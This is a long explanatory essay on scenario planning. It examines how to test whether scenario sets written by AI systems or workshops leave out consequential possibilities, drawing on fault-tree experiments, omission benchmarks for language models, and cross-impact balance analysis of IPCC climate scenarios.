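# Testing whether AI-generated scenario sets leave out consequential possibilities

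## What a scenario set is and what it can leave out

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for the future without forecasting it. An organisation that faces a decision with long-term consequences, such as a government setting energy policy or a town building a waste plant, describes several ways the future could unfold and works out how its plans would fare in each. Each description is a scenario, and the scenarios that planners produce for one decision form a scenario set.

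The method became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planning group wrote a set of scenarios, ranging from producer states restricting the oil supply to growth continuing without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind.

Planners now also ask AI systems to write the sets. In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 experts in 55 countries. The Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that two-thirds of them used AI in their work, and that 63 per cent of those users applied it to developing scenarios. Some users said AI made scenario work faster and more complete. Other respondents said AI systems struggle to pick up low-probability signals and possible disruptions because they draw on existing knowledge.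 These are impressions, and the survey did not test any scenario sets. Settling the disagreement requires a way to tell whether a set leaves out a possibility that would have changed the decision.

### Scenarios, forecasts and the two-driver grid

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and time proves it right or wrong. According to the UK's Government Office for Science, traditional forecasting extends past trends, which works only while the world stays broadly the same. A scenario is an account of something that could happen, without a claim that it will. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) describes scenarios as plausible narratives, each with its own assumptions and drivers. A driver is an uncertain factor, such as the price of oil or the birth rate, whose outcome distinguishes one scenario from another. *The Futures Toolkit*, the Government Office for Science's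 manual for policymakers, recommends looking at least five and usually 10 to 20 years ahead. According to the manual, no single scenario is likely to come true, though parts of several probably will.

A serious complaint about a scenario set is that it had no scenario for something that happened or could have happened. A scenario's failure to happen is not enough to fault the set. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the five usual criteria for quality: each scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects, and the set should be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure and do not merely vary one story. None of these criteria concerns what is missing, and even scenarios that differ sharply can all leave out the same possibility.

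Most workshops produce three to five scenarios, and the most common method is to cross two drivers in a grid. The Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet for people who run such workshops, describes the steps. Participants start with at least ten uncertainties that were rated both important and hard to predict in an earlier session. They restate each one as a line between two opposite outcomes, sort the lines into two categories (such as technological and social) and vote for the most significant line in each. The two winning lines become the axes of the grid, and each of its four quarters becomes a scenario. In the worksheet's example, one axis runs from a short to a long pandemic and the other from cross-border collaboration to national isolation. Groups then spend 15 minutes on each quarter, describing what work, politics or schooling would be like in that scenario.

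In under an hour, participants vote out at least eight of the ten uncertainties, which can then enter the set only as details within a quarter of the grid. British officials used the same kind of grid in their Net Zero Society project, a study of how society might change by 2050. One axis was growth and technological progress, the other was social cohesion and trust in institutions, and each combined three narrower axes. The high end of the growth axis joined cheap low-carbon transport with investment in new low-carbon homes, while the low end joined cheap high-carbon transport with badly insulated old housing. No quarter combined cheap low-carbon transport with badly insulated homes. The six narrower axes, with two ends each, allow 64 combinations, and the grid has room for four. Many of the other 60 may make little sense, and participants could have mentioned a mixture within a quarter.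 But the workshop has no step for checking whether any of the discarded combinations mattered.

The set is kept small because someone has to work through each scenario and ask what it would do to the plan, and few committees will do that for forty scenarios. The officials concede in the toolkit that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can reasonably include, and that choosing among them is "as much art as science".

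### How AI systems produce scenario sets

Time limits a workshop far more than it limits an AI system. Planners use AI to generate scenarios by prompting a chatbot directly, simulating a panel of experts, or running a planning program.

Direct prompting is the simplest way to generate scenarios with AI. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, a guide online by July 2025, contains seven prompts from two staff members who needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had minutes for a process that normally takes weeks. The first prompt describes the organisation, the people it deals with and the wider factors around it. The next three ask for the organisation's main objectives, for changes among its partners that could disrupt those objectives, and for the most surprising and damaging or helpful changes in the wider world. The fifth asks for four contrasting stories that combine these elements, each with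 a catchy name. The last two ask for strategic questions and a summary table.

A possibility can drop out at several of these points. The user writes the opening description, so any factor the user never considered will be missing unless the model supplies it. The prompts ask only for the most important or most surprising changes, and the model then condenses those lists into four stories. The staff members tell users to add to the lists from their own research, which is sensible but adds only what the users already have. They also warn that the technique is unproven, and that without thorough review the results would not meet the standards for official publications.

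A simulated panel adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaced the experts with copies of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. Each copy received a randomly drawn nationality, education and field of work. Over five rounds, the copies answered questions about the future of generative AI, and another copy, acting as organiser, turned the answers into new questions. The study ran this procedure 12 times in February 2025, with 5 or 15 simulated experts and 5 or 15 questions.

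The panel produced a discussion of themes, not a finished set of stories, but its output shows how such a panel can miss things. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs and economic disparities in 11. Sustainability came up in 3 and psychological effects in 2, so a planner who ran the panel once would probably have read nothing about either. Risks came up only tangentially throughout, which the researchers attribute partly to how they framed their questions. More runs would help catch a theme that comes up one time in four, but not one the model never raises. All the simulated experts here drew on the same training data, which ended in October 2023. A current model's training data would cover later events, but a panel of its copies would still share that one source.

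A planning program works from rules, not from learned text. An analyst writes down the starting situation and the events that could occur, along with what each event requires and changes. The program then searches for every sequence that the rules allow. Abdelwahed and colleagues published one such program, Polyscene, in October 2026. It returns one scenario for each outcome that a limited number of events can reach. In their simplified version of the Shell case, a war breaks out, which allows the United States to resupply its ally, which in turn allows the oil cartel to impose an embargo. The program does not rank futures by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar ones. But an event that the analyst left out of the rules cannot appear in any scenario. This limit is the model boundary, and a plain list of drivers has one too.

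### Deep uncertainty and consequential possibilities

Planners mostly use scenarios when they face deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy institute RAND, applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the right model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. Planning a sea wall can involve all three. Scientists may disagree about how ice sheets melt and how likely the sea is to rise a metre by 2100, and residents may disagree about what a beach is worth compared with a street of houses.

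With agreed probabilities, an engineer can ignore every flood rarer than one in a thousand years and state exactly how much risk that leaves. This usual justification for leaving something out is not available under deep uncertainty, because without agreed probabilities nobody can calculate the risk that lies outside the scenario set.

Including every possibility is not a practical way to avoid omissions. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each make 1,024 combinations, and discussing each combination for 15 minutes would take a group 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. An eleventh uncertainty would double that time. A complete list also would not help planners choose between plans, because every plan fails in at least one possible future.

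A better approach is to start from the decision. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, begins with a proposed plan, stress-tests it through analysis, and then looks for new or revised plans that hold up better. He contrasts this with "predict then act", which means first estimating future conditions and then picking the best plan for them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had made the same shift in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, where they asked which actions today would serve long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring.

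The omissions that matter are consequential possibilities, which are possible futures that would change the choice of plan if planners considered them, or make the plan fail if they happened. How dramatic a future is does not determine whether it is consequential.

Planners use AI for fairly small decisions. Persson, Amann and colleagues tested a workshop that used generative AI to create scenarios about recycling in the Swedish municipality of Borås (*Co-Creating the Future with AI*). Suppose a town faces a similar question. It can build a sorting plant, which costs €4 million a year however much waste comes in, or rent capacity elsewhere at €100 a tonne. The plant is cheaper above 40,000 tonnes a year. The town currently receives 12,000 tonnes a year from a neighbouring town. The planners ask a chatbot for four scenarios based on two drivers, population and waste per resident.

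| Scenario | Tonnes a year | Plant's cost per tonne | Tonnes if the neighbour leaves | Plant's cost per tonne then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people, 300 kg each | 42,000 | €95 | 30,000 | €133 |
| 100,000 people, 330 kg each | 45,000 | €89 | 33,000 | €121 |
| 110,000 people, 300 kg each | 45,000 | €89 | 33,000 | €121 |
| 110,000 people, 330 kg each | 48,300 | €83 | 36,300 | €110 |

The plant is a better choice than renting in all four scenarios. If the neighbour stopped sending its waste, renting would be better in all four, so the set leaves out a consequential possibility. It also leaves out the end of printed newspapers. If that removed 1,000 tonnes of waste, the plant would still cost less than €100 a tonne in the scenario with the least waste, so this omission would do no harm.

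Whether a possibility is consequential depends on both the facts and what the parties value. A council willing to pay an extra €35 a tonne to keep jobs in the town would build the plant whether or not the neighbour stayed. Under deep uncertainty the parties may disagree about what matters, and therefore about whether the set has a gap.

### Four standards of completeness

To call a scenario set incomplete, we need a standard for what it should have contained. That standard can come from a reference list, a model, the assumptions of a plan, or later events. The town's set does well by some of these standards and badly by others.

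To check a set against a reference list, someone compiles possibilities or drivers from another source and counts how many appear in the set. The Government Office for Science suggests a coarse version for workshops, in which participants sort their drivers into political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental ones to make sure they have missed nothing important. Suppose the town's planners use a ministry handbook that lists population, waste per resident, packaging rules, prices for recycled material, and sorting habits. The chatbot's four stories mention all five, so the set passes, but the handbook does not include the neighbour. Even the six broad categories might not have exposed this gap, since one mention of packaging rules is enough to fill the legal category.

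With a model, the checker can search more thoroughly by running it over many combinations of inputs and looking for results that no scenario in the set matches. The town's spreadsheet multiplies population by waste per resident and adds 12,000 tonnes for the neighbour's contribution. Every combination within the planners' ranges gives between 42,000 and 48,300 tonnes, so no run favours renting, and the set passes again. More runs would give the same result because the spreadsheet treats the neighbour's contribution as a constant.

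To check a scenario set against a plan's assumptions, a planner lists what must be true for the plan to work and asks, for each item, whether it fails in any scenario. The plant needs 40,000 tonnes of waste a year throughout its life, say 20 years, and the town produces at most 36,300 by itself. The plan therefore assumes that the neighbour will keep sending waste for 20 years, but the neighbour's contract runs for five. No scenario has the contract end, so the set fails the check. Assumption-based planning, a method developed for the US Army, calls this assumption load-bearing, meaning that its failure would force a significant change in the plan. The check works only if someone first recognises that the neighbour's 12,000 tonnes are an assumption and not a fact. It also applies to one plan at a time. Renting doesn't depend on the neighbour, so a planner who had examined only that plan would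 have had no reason to ask about the contract.

Later events are the only standard for judging a scenario set that no planner or modeller writes. They usually arrive too late to help with the decision, so researchers sometimes run a backtest, in which they produce scenarios from the information available at a past date and compare them with what then happened. This is awkward with a language model, because its training text may already describe the events it is supposed to anticipate. A backtest also covers only one course of events. It would reveal the gap in the town's set if the neighbour built its own plant in the sixth year, but not if the neighbour renewed its contract, even though in both cases the town committed itself for 20 years without considering the loss of those 12,000 tonnes.

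## An experiment on whether people notice missing branches

Most scenario sets are never checked against any of those four standards. Instead, someone who knows the subject reads the draft and decides whether anything important is missing. *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested how reliable such judgments are.

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure is at the top, and the branches below it divide the possible causes into categories and then into finer ones. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of technologies like nuclear power, where accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them. A cause that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the estimate. The psychologists chose a more familiar failure, a car that will not start.

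### The car that would not start

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a seventh branch labeled "all other problems". One group of college students saw all seven. A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Each student imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start and divided them among the branches shown. Every group read a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

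The three psychologists repeated the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students with the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group could not see those three branches, so it should have put 46.8 delays under "all other problems", six times as many, but its figure only doubled. The group put more than 30 of the 39 delays under the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, which were still on its tree.

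A repeat of the study gave the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This second finding is more worrying for planners. A council that reads four scenarios in which its waste plant pays for itself may overlook the neighbouring town's contract and also come away thinking the plant is safer than it is.

The psychologists then gave the task to professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Lack of knowledge can hardly explain this, since any mechanic knows that cars have ignition systems.

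Two features of the design limit what a planner can learn from the experiment. The 46.8 figure comes from the judgments of students who saw the full tree, and nobody compared it with records of real breakdowns. The standard is therefore a list the experimenters wrote, which may have had gaps of its own. The subjects were also asked to estimate proportions, not to name what was missing. A mechanic asked to look for gaps might have quickly named the ignition system. The experiment shows what happens when people use a list for some task other than looking for gaps, much like a committee with a draft scenario set. Experts who reviewed an AI-written list of product risks called it comprehensive and then added to it.

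### Why the missing causes got so little weight

Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. A branch on the page brings examples to mind, but when it is deleted, readers have to think of them unaided. Slovic and colleagues had seen the same habit in other studies, where people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed roughly 11 times as many.

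Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that a cause can fit under more than one branch, so someone who no longer sees a starting-system branch may count a bad starter cable as a battery problem. Credibility means that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything that matters. The researchers varied the cover story to test credibility, and separately watched people generate causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity added to the problem.

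Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler generalized the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so spelling out what an event includes raises its judged probability. "Death from an accident" seems less likely than "death from a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident", though the two are the same event. On this view, people assign too little probability to "all other problems" because it is the vaguest description on the page.

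Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50 per cent on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 per cent on the short list to 16 per cent on the long one.

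The researchers also checked whether people overestimate the probability of any outcome they are asked about. On average, one group of medical students put a heart patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78 per cent, and another group put his chance of dying there at 21 per cent, for a total of 99. When separate groups of doctors each judged one of four possible outcomes, their answers added up to 164 per cent.

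In their last experiment, medical students read about a woman with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus, and said whether they would order a brain scan. Every version of the case notes included a statement that many diagnoses were possible. When the notes named only sinusitis, 20 per cent of students recommended the scan; when they also named four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did. Leaving possibilities off the list changed what students chose to do, even though the notes made clear that the list was incomplete.

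Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a rival explanation that does not involve memory, in which people start by giving every listed option an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. The fault tree results fit this rather well. "All other problems" would start at 14 per cent with seven branches and 25 per cent with four. This increase of three-quarters is not far from the doubling in the experiment, and far below the sixfold rise that consistency required.

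The two accounts have different implications for reviewers. If the availability account is right, having people write down their own causes before they see the list should help. If the equal-shares account is right, splitting "all other problems" into three lines would raise its total even if nobody thought of anything new, and a reviewer's estimate of how much a set leaves out would partly depend on the layout of the form.

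Later studies found more benefit from expertise than the study of mechanics did. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found that the bias shrank with knowledge of the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit such probabilities professionally, were still prone to it. An expert reviewer is worth having, but even a good expert's judgment that a scenario set looks complete is weak evidence that it is.

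### Language models looking for missing text

A language model could take over the reviewing, and it would not get tired. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify what has been removed from a text. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and sets of changes to computer code, then gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks.

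The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found (its recall) with the share of its answers that were right. A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall, but only a tenth of its answers would be right, so its F1 score would be about 18 per cent.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
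| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These are five of the 14 models, with scores in per cent. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5 per cent. They suspect deletions are harder to detect because of the transformer, the design behind these models, which weighs the pieces of its input against each other and has nothing to weigh where a line is missing. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average when the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line.

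The marker suggests that a table of drivers and outcomes, with its empty cells left visible, can help a human or machine reviewer notice omissions that are not visible in four finished stories. Like any list of drivers, though, the table has a model boundary, so it has no blank cell for a driver that was left out.

The scores are out of date, because the 14 models date from spring 2025 or earlier and planners now use far stronger ones. A current model that can run code could also solve these tasks with a file-comparison program. But even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can find what a scenario set leaves out, because AbsenceBench gives the model the original, while a planner has only the shortened version. The scores also don't show whether models do better or worse than the mechanics, who never saw the missing branches.

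Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use a method that doesn't require an original, which is somewhat closer to the planner's position. They judge an AI system's answer against a collection of background texts, which they assume to contain all the key information along with plenty that is irrelevant. The score is the number of relevant statements from the collection that the answer includes, divided by the number it should have included. For scenario sets, this is recall measured against a reference list that software extracts from documents.

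They built the list of missing statements in three ways. The most laborious method splits the answer and the documents into statements, drops the irrelevant ones, and uses a language model to decide for each pair whether one statement implies the other. An answer of 20 statements and a collection of 100 would need 13,900 decisions. This method produces a minimal list of what to add, since a specific statement makes the general ones it implies unnecessary. Another method turns the texts into questions and compares the answers found in each text. The simplest method is to give a language model the request, the documents and the answer, and ask it what is missing.

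The researchers tested the three methods on answers known to draw on only some of the background texts, so they knew in advance what each answer lacked. The simplest method did surprisingly well against the other two, but it was less robust and its results were less detailed and harder to interpret.

The town's planners could use the simple method today by collecting the ministry's handbook, the council minutes and the contract with the neighbouring town, and asking a model what the four scenarios leave out. If they include the contract, the model has a good chance of mentioning its five-year term. But the score weights all statements equally, so a set that includes 39 of 40 relevant statements scores 97.5 per cent whether the missing one concerns the contract or the end of printed newspapers. The filter also keeps only statements relevant to the request. If the planners asked for scenarios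 about population and recycling habits, it might remove a clause on contract length.

### Planting an omission

The 1978 experiment and the test by Dejl and colleagues share a design that a planner can borrow. The planner deletes a possibility known to be consequential from a scenario set, then sees whether the checker finds it.

Suppose the town's set has a fifth scenario, in which the neighbour leaves in the sixth year. The tester removes it, along with any mention of it in the summary or the other stories, since a stray reference would give it away. The checker, a person or a model, receives the remaining four scenarios and the description of the decision. The tester does not reveal that anything was removed. The checker must name up to five missing possibilities that would change the choice, and explain why. The limit of five serves the same purpose as the F1 measure, because a checker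 allowed 200 guesses would name almost any omission. The explanation matters because a checker could mention the neighbour without noticing that the plant would then fall below 40,000 tonnes, and so find the omission but not its importance.

The same checker should also review the complete set of five. If it reports the loss of the neighbour as missing when the set includes it, it is listing common risks rather than checking the set. The 1978 version can also be run on models at little expense. One copy estimates how likely the plant is to lose money for reasons outside a full list of causes, and a fresh copy, which has not seen that list, does the same for a pruned one. The experimenter then compares the two estimates.

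A single deletion is weak evidence, so the tester repeats the exercise with other possibilities and other decisions. A checker that finds 16 of 20 omissions has a success rate of 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent. A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one, because if a checker misses half of the omissions its testers already know about, nobody should rely on it to find unknown ones.

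The share of planted omissions that a checker finds may not be a reliable guide to how many real gaps remain. Planted omissions are possibilities that someone had already thought of, and real gaps are ones that the set's authors missed, so there is little reason to believe that the two are equally easy to find. Suppose the checker finds 80 per cent of the planted omissions and also finds eight real gaps. If it finds real gaps at the same rate, there were ten in all and two remain. If it finds only a quarter of them, there were 32 and 24 remain.

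The problem is worst when the same model writes the set and checks it. The tester can then delete only scenarios that the model was able to produce, so it will probably produce them again, and the score will look excellent. A fairer test uses possibilities from another source, such as the town's contracts officer or events from after the model's training data ends. If the model's set already lacks such a possibility, the tester can give the checker the set unchanged.

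## Climate emissions scenarios checked for missing combinations

The checkers in the last section, human or machine, had to think of missing possibilities themselves. A computer can do part of that work by listing every combination of a set of drivers and picking out the ones whose parts fit together. Schweizer and Kriegler did this for a widely used set of climate scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012) and found that the set underrepresented one kind of future.

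### Four storylines and forty scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Climate modellers needed figures for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, which depend on population, wealth and the fuels people burn. Six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios. The panel assigned them no probabilities and called them all equally valid.

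The 40 scenarios were based on four written storylines. In A1, economies grow very fast, poor regions catch up with rich ones, and world population peaks around the middle of the century. In A2, regions develop separately, population keeps rising, and economic growth and innovation are slower and more uneven. B1 has the same population as A1, but economies shift quickly towards services, information and clean technology, and societies seek global solutions to environmental problems. In B2, societies seek local solutions, economic growth is moderate, and population rises more slowly than in A2. The four storylines resemble the quarters of a grid, with one axis running from global to regional and the other from economic to environmental priorities.

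The IPCC's 40 emissions scenarios cover only four storylines. Of the 40, 26 use common assumptions about population and economic output, and the other 14 reinterpret the same storylines. Energy supply varied widely only within the A1 storyline, which the IPCC teams split into fossil-heavy, mostly non-fossil (A1T) and balanced versions. That split alone produced almost as wide a range of emissions as varying the other main drivers, such as population and economic development. The teams considered similar splits for the other storylines but pursued them only to a limited degree, to keep the number of scenarios down.

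The teams relied on the storylines to keep the drivers compatible with each other. For example, the IPCC's *A Roadmap to the SRES Scenarios* notes that rapid technological change would fit poorly with low productivity and stagnant incomes. This kind of judgment applies only to whole stories that someone has already thought of writing.

### How cross-impact balance analysis works

Cross-impact balance analysis replaces the judgment about whole stories with many small judgments about pairs of developments. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the procedure. Analysts choose the drivers and give each one a few possible states. Experts then judge how strongly each state of each driver promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, usually on a scale from +3 (strongly promotes) to −3 (strongly hinders). According to *Socio-technical energy scenarios*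 (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020), a typical study has 10 to 20 drivers with two to four states each.

Suppose a climate panel uses only three drivers: economic growth (fast or slow), progress in clean technology (rapid or slow) and energy supply (mostly clean or mostly coal). The scores in this table are made up for illustration.

| If this is the case | Fast growth | Rapid progress | Clean energy |
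|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | | +1 | −1 |
| Slow growth | | −1 | +1 |
| Rapid progress | +2 | | +2 |
| Slow progress | −1 | | −2 |
| Mostly clean energy | −1 | +2 | |
| Mostly coal | +2 | −2 | |

Each opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed, so coal's effect on fast growth is scored +2 and its effect on slow growth −2. The +2 might reflect that coal is cheap and easy to get. Fast growth counts slightly against clean energy because a booming economy burns whatever fuel is available.

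The combination of fast growth, slow progress and coal is consistent because each driver is in the state with the highest sum of contributions from the other two drivers. For growth, slow progress gives fast growth −1 and coal gives it +2, so fast growth has a sum of +1 and slow growth has −1. For technology, rapid progress gets +1 from fast growth and −2 from coal, so it has a sum of −1 and slow progress has +1. For energy, clean supply gets −1 and −2, so it has a sum of −3 and coal has +3. A state tied for the highest sum also counts.

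In symbols, let C(a, b) be the score that state a gives to state b. A combination is consistent if, for every driver, the sum of C(a, chosen state) over the other drivers' states a is at least as large as the sum of C(a, b) for any alternative state b. The same arithmetic for all eight combinations gives this result:

| Growth | Progress | Energy | Sum for fast growth | Sum for rapid progress | Sum for clean energy | Drivers in the wrong state |
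|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Rapid | Clean | +1 | +3 | +1 | None |
| Fast | Rapid | Coal | +4 | −1 | +1 | Progress, energy |
| Fast | Slow | Clean | −2 | +3 | −3 | All |
| Fast | Slow | Coal | +1 | −1 | −3 | None |
| Slow | Rapid | Clean | +1 | +1 | +3 | Growth |
| Slow | Rapid | Coal | +4 | −3 | +3 | All |
| Slow | Slow | Clean | −2 | +1 | −1 | Progress, energy |
| Slow | Slow | Coal | +1 | −3 | −1 | Growth |

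The only consistent combinations are an economic boom on clean energy and one on coal. If an AI system had written scenarios for this panel covering only the clean-energy boom and a stagnant economy stuck on coal, the coal boom would be a possible omission. The stagnation scenario would also be doubtful, because under these scores cheap coal should get the economy growing again.

Analysts also measure how badly a combination fails. For each driver, they find the gap between the highest sum and the sum of the chosen state, then take the largest of these gaps. The stagnation story fails by 2, while slow growth with rapid progress and coal fails by 8. Analysts decide how much failure to tolerate, and the choice can matter a good deal. With a tolerance of 2, six of the eight combinations would pass.

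Changing a single score can also change which scenarios are consistent, and two sensible economists could easily differ by a point or two. If coal's effect on fast growth were scored 0 instead of +2, the coal boom would become inconsistent and the stagnation consistent. With a score of +1, the growth outcomes would tie and both scenarios would pass.

With more drivers, the sums begin to reveal patterns that nobody entered in the table directly. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people each agree, disagree or have no opinion on a question, which makes 243 combinations. Only two are consistent, one in which nobody has an opinion and one in which Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree. Tom and Ray take the same position in both, although neither directly influences the other.

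A workshop would need 256 hours to discuss every combination of ten two-state drivers, but the table for those drivers needs only 360 scores. Experts in a later climate study gave 108 scores in an hour or less, and at that rate the table would take under three and a half hours. The six narrower axes behind the British officials' grid would have needed 120 scores.

### The gap in the climate scenarios

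Schweizer's *Energy Fellowship Report* summarises a first application to the IPCC scenarios, from the doctorate she finished in 2010. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the 2000 report, were perfectly consistent and remained consistent when she altered the judgments. The consistency of the mostly non-fossil A1T scenarios depended much more on one judgment, and increased substantially when she assumed that globally oriented environmental policy pushes harder towards clean energy. She concluded that the IPCC's scenarios were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends.

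The 2012 study reached a similar result. The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and highly carbon-intensive development was underrepresented, although the set included the fossil-heavy version of A1. Varying energy supply mainly within A1 may explain part of the gap, because it left little room for other societies that burn a lot of coal.

Researchers then used the method on the successor to those scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, while it was still in preparation. The pathways are five storylines that differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a warmer climate. The researchers asked 74 experts which factors mattered most, received 25 answers in time and settled on 13, including population, income, carbon intensity, extreme poverty and the quality of governance. With three possible trends for each factor, there were 1,594,323 combinations.

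A full table needed 1,404 scores, so 19 experts each scored only the part in their own field. Software ranked every combination, and the researchers examined the 1,000 most consistent. These had inconsistency scores of at most 9, compared with 93 or more for the worst combinations. In the top 1,000, poor governance consistently occurred with greater difficulty in adapting. Many of the models that turn storylines into emissions have no variable for governance, so running such a model more times could not have revealed that pattern.

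### What the method can miss

The 1.5 million combinations are exhaustive only within the 13 factors. The researchers dropped most of the factors that fewer than a quarter of their respondents picked, a selection much like the workshop vote except that it kept 13 factors instead of two. *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition* (Song, Zhang and Lu, 2025) lists the choice of drivers and the scoring as the method's two subjective steps. The choice of drivers is harder to check afterwards, because an omitted driver doesn't appear in the table, whereas a critic can change a doubtful score there and rerun the program, as Schweizer did.

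Her list did not treat energy and emissions policies as explicit factors, and she recommended that later studies do so. Policy then became central to the argument about whether very high emissions are plausible. In 2010 she could cite research showing that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. By 2026, however, the team designing scenarios for the next international round of climate model runs, led by Detlef van Vuuren, had judged the highest emissions in the previous round implausible, citing cheaper renewable power, climate policy and recent emissions. The new range still includes a high scenario, but its emissions are lower than those in the previous round's highest scenario.

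This does not make the 2012 finding wrong, because the analysis tested whether assumptions fit together, and by the judgments of the time those of a coal-heavy world did. Song and colleagues stress that a consistent scenario may still be unlikely. But the omission may still have been harmful, since such a future now looks implausible partly because governments acted to avoid it. An engineer who designed a sea wall in 2005 to last until 2100 had good reason to ask how it would perform in a coal-heavy world. The method scores how well assumptions fit together, not how they would affect decisions like this one, so it cannot identify which missing combinations are consequential.

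The filter can also remove a possibility that matters. Schweizer interpreted the less consistent IPCC scenarios as unstable or transitional rather than impossible. A decade of economic stagnation and dependence on coal could ruin a power company even if the economy later recovered. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) extends the method to include such periods. He applies a shock to the table or the sums, follows the drivers from one period to the next, and records how far each period is from a consistent state.

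The scoring also hides some kinds of ignorance. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies the method to interlocking global crises. A zero there can mean that one state hardly affects another, that its effects cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge, and the sums treat all three alike. Because each score covers a pair of states, the basic method also can't represent an effect that appears only when two conditions hold together, unless the analyst adds a special rule.

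### Language models as the judges

Researchers have begun to give the tedious work of scoring to language models. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They prompted the simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required them to agree on one answer to each question. The panel picked 15 drivers with three states each, which gives about 14.3 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

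A program then generated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps. For each, it drew the scores at random around the panel's figures, with a wider spread where the confidence rating was lower. Pathways could also receive random shocks. Varying the scores is a reasonable way to handle the coal score, where a difference of one or two points decided which futures passed, but the spread depends on confidence ratings from the same model that supplied the scores.

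The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can trace any score back to the argument for it, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. It is unclear how good the scores are, because Ross and Ross report no comparison with scores from human experts. Like the simulated Delphi panel, the five experts share one set of training data, and a mistaken belief about hydrogen, for example, could appear in all of them. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help to the extent that the models make different errors.

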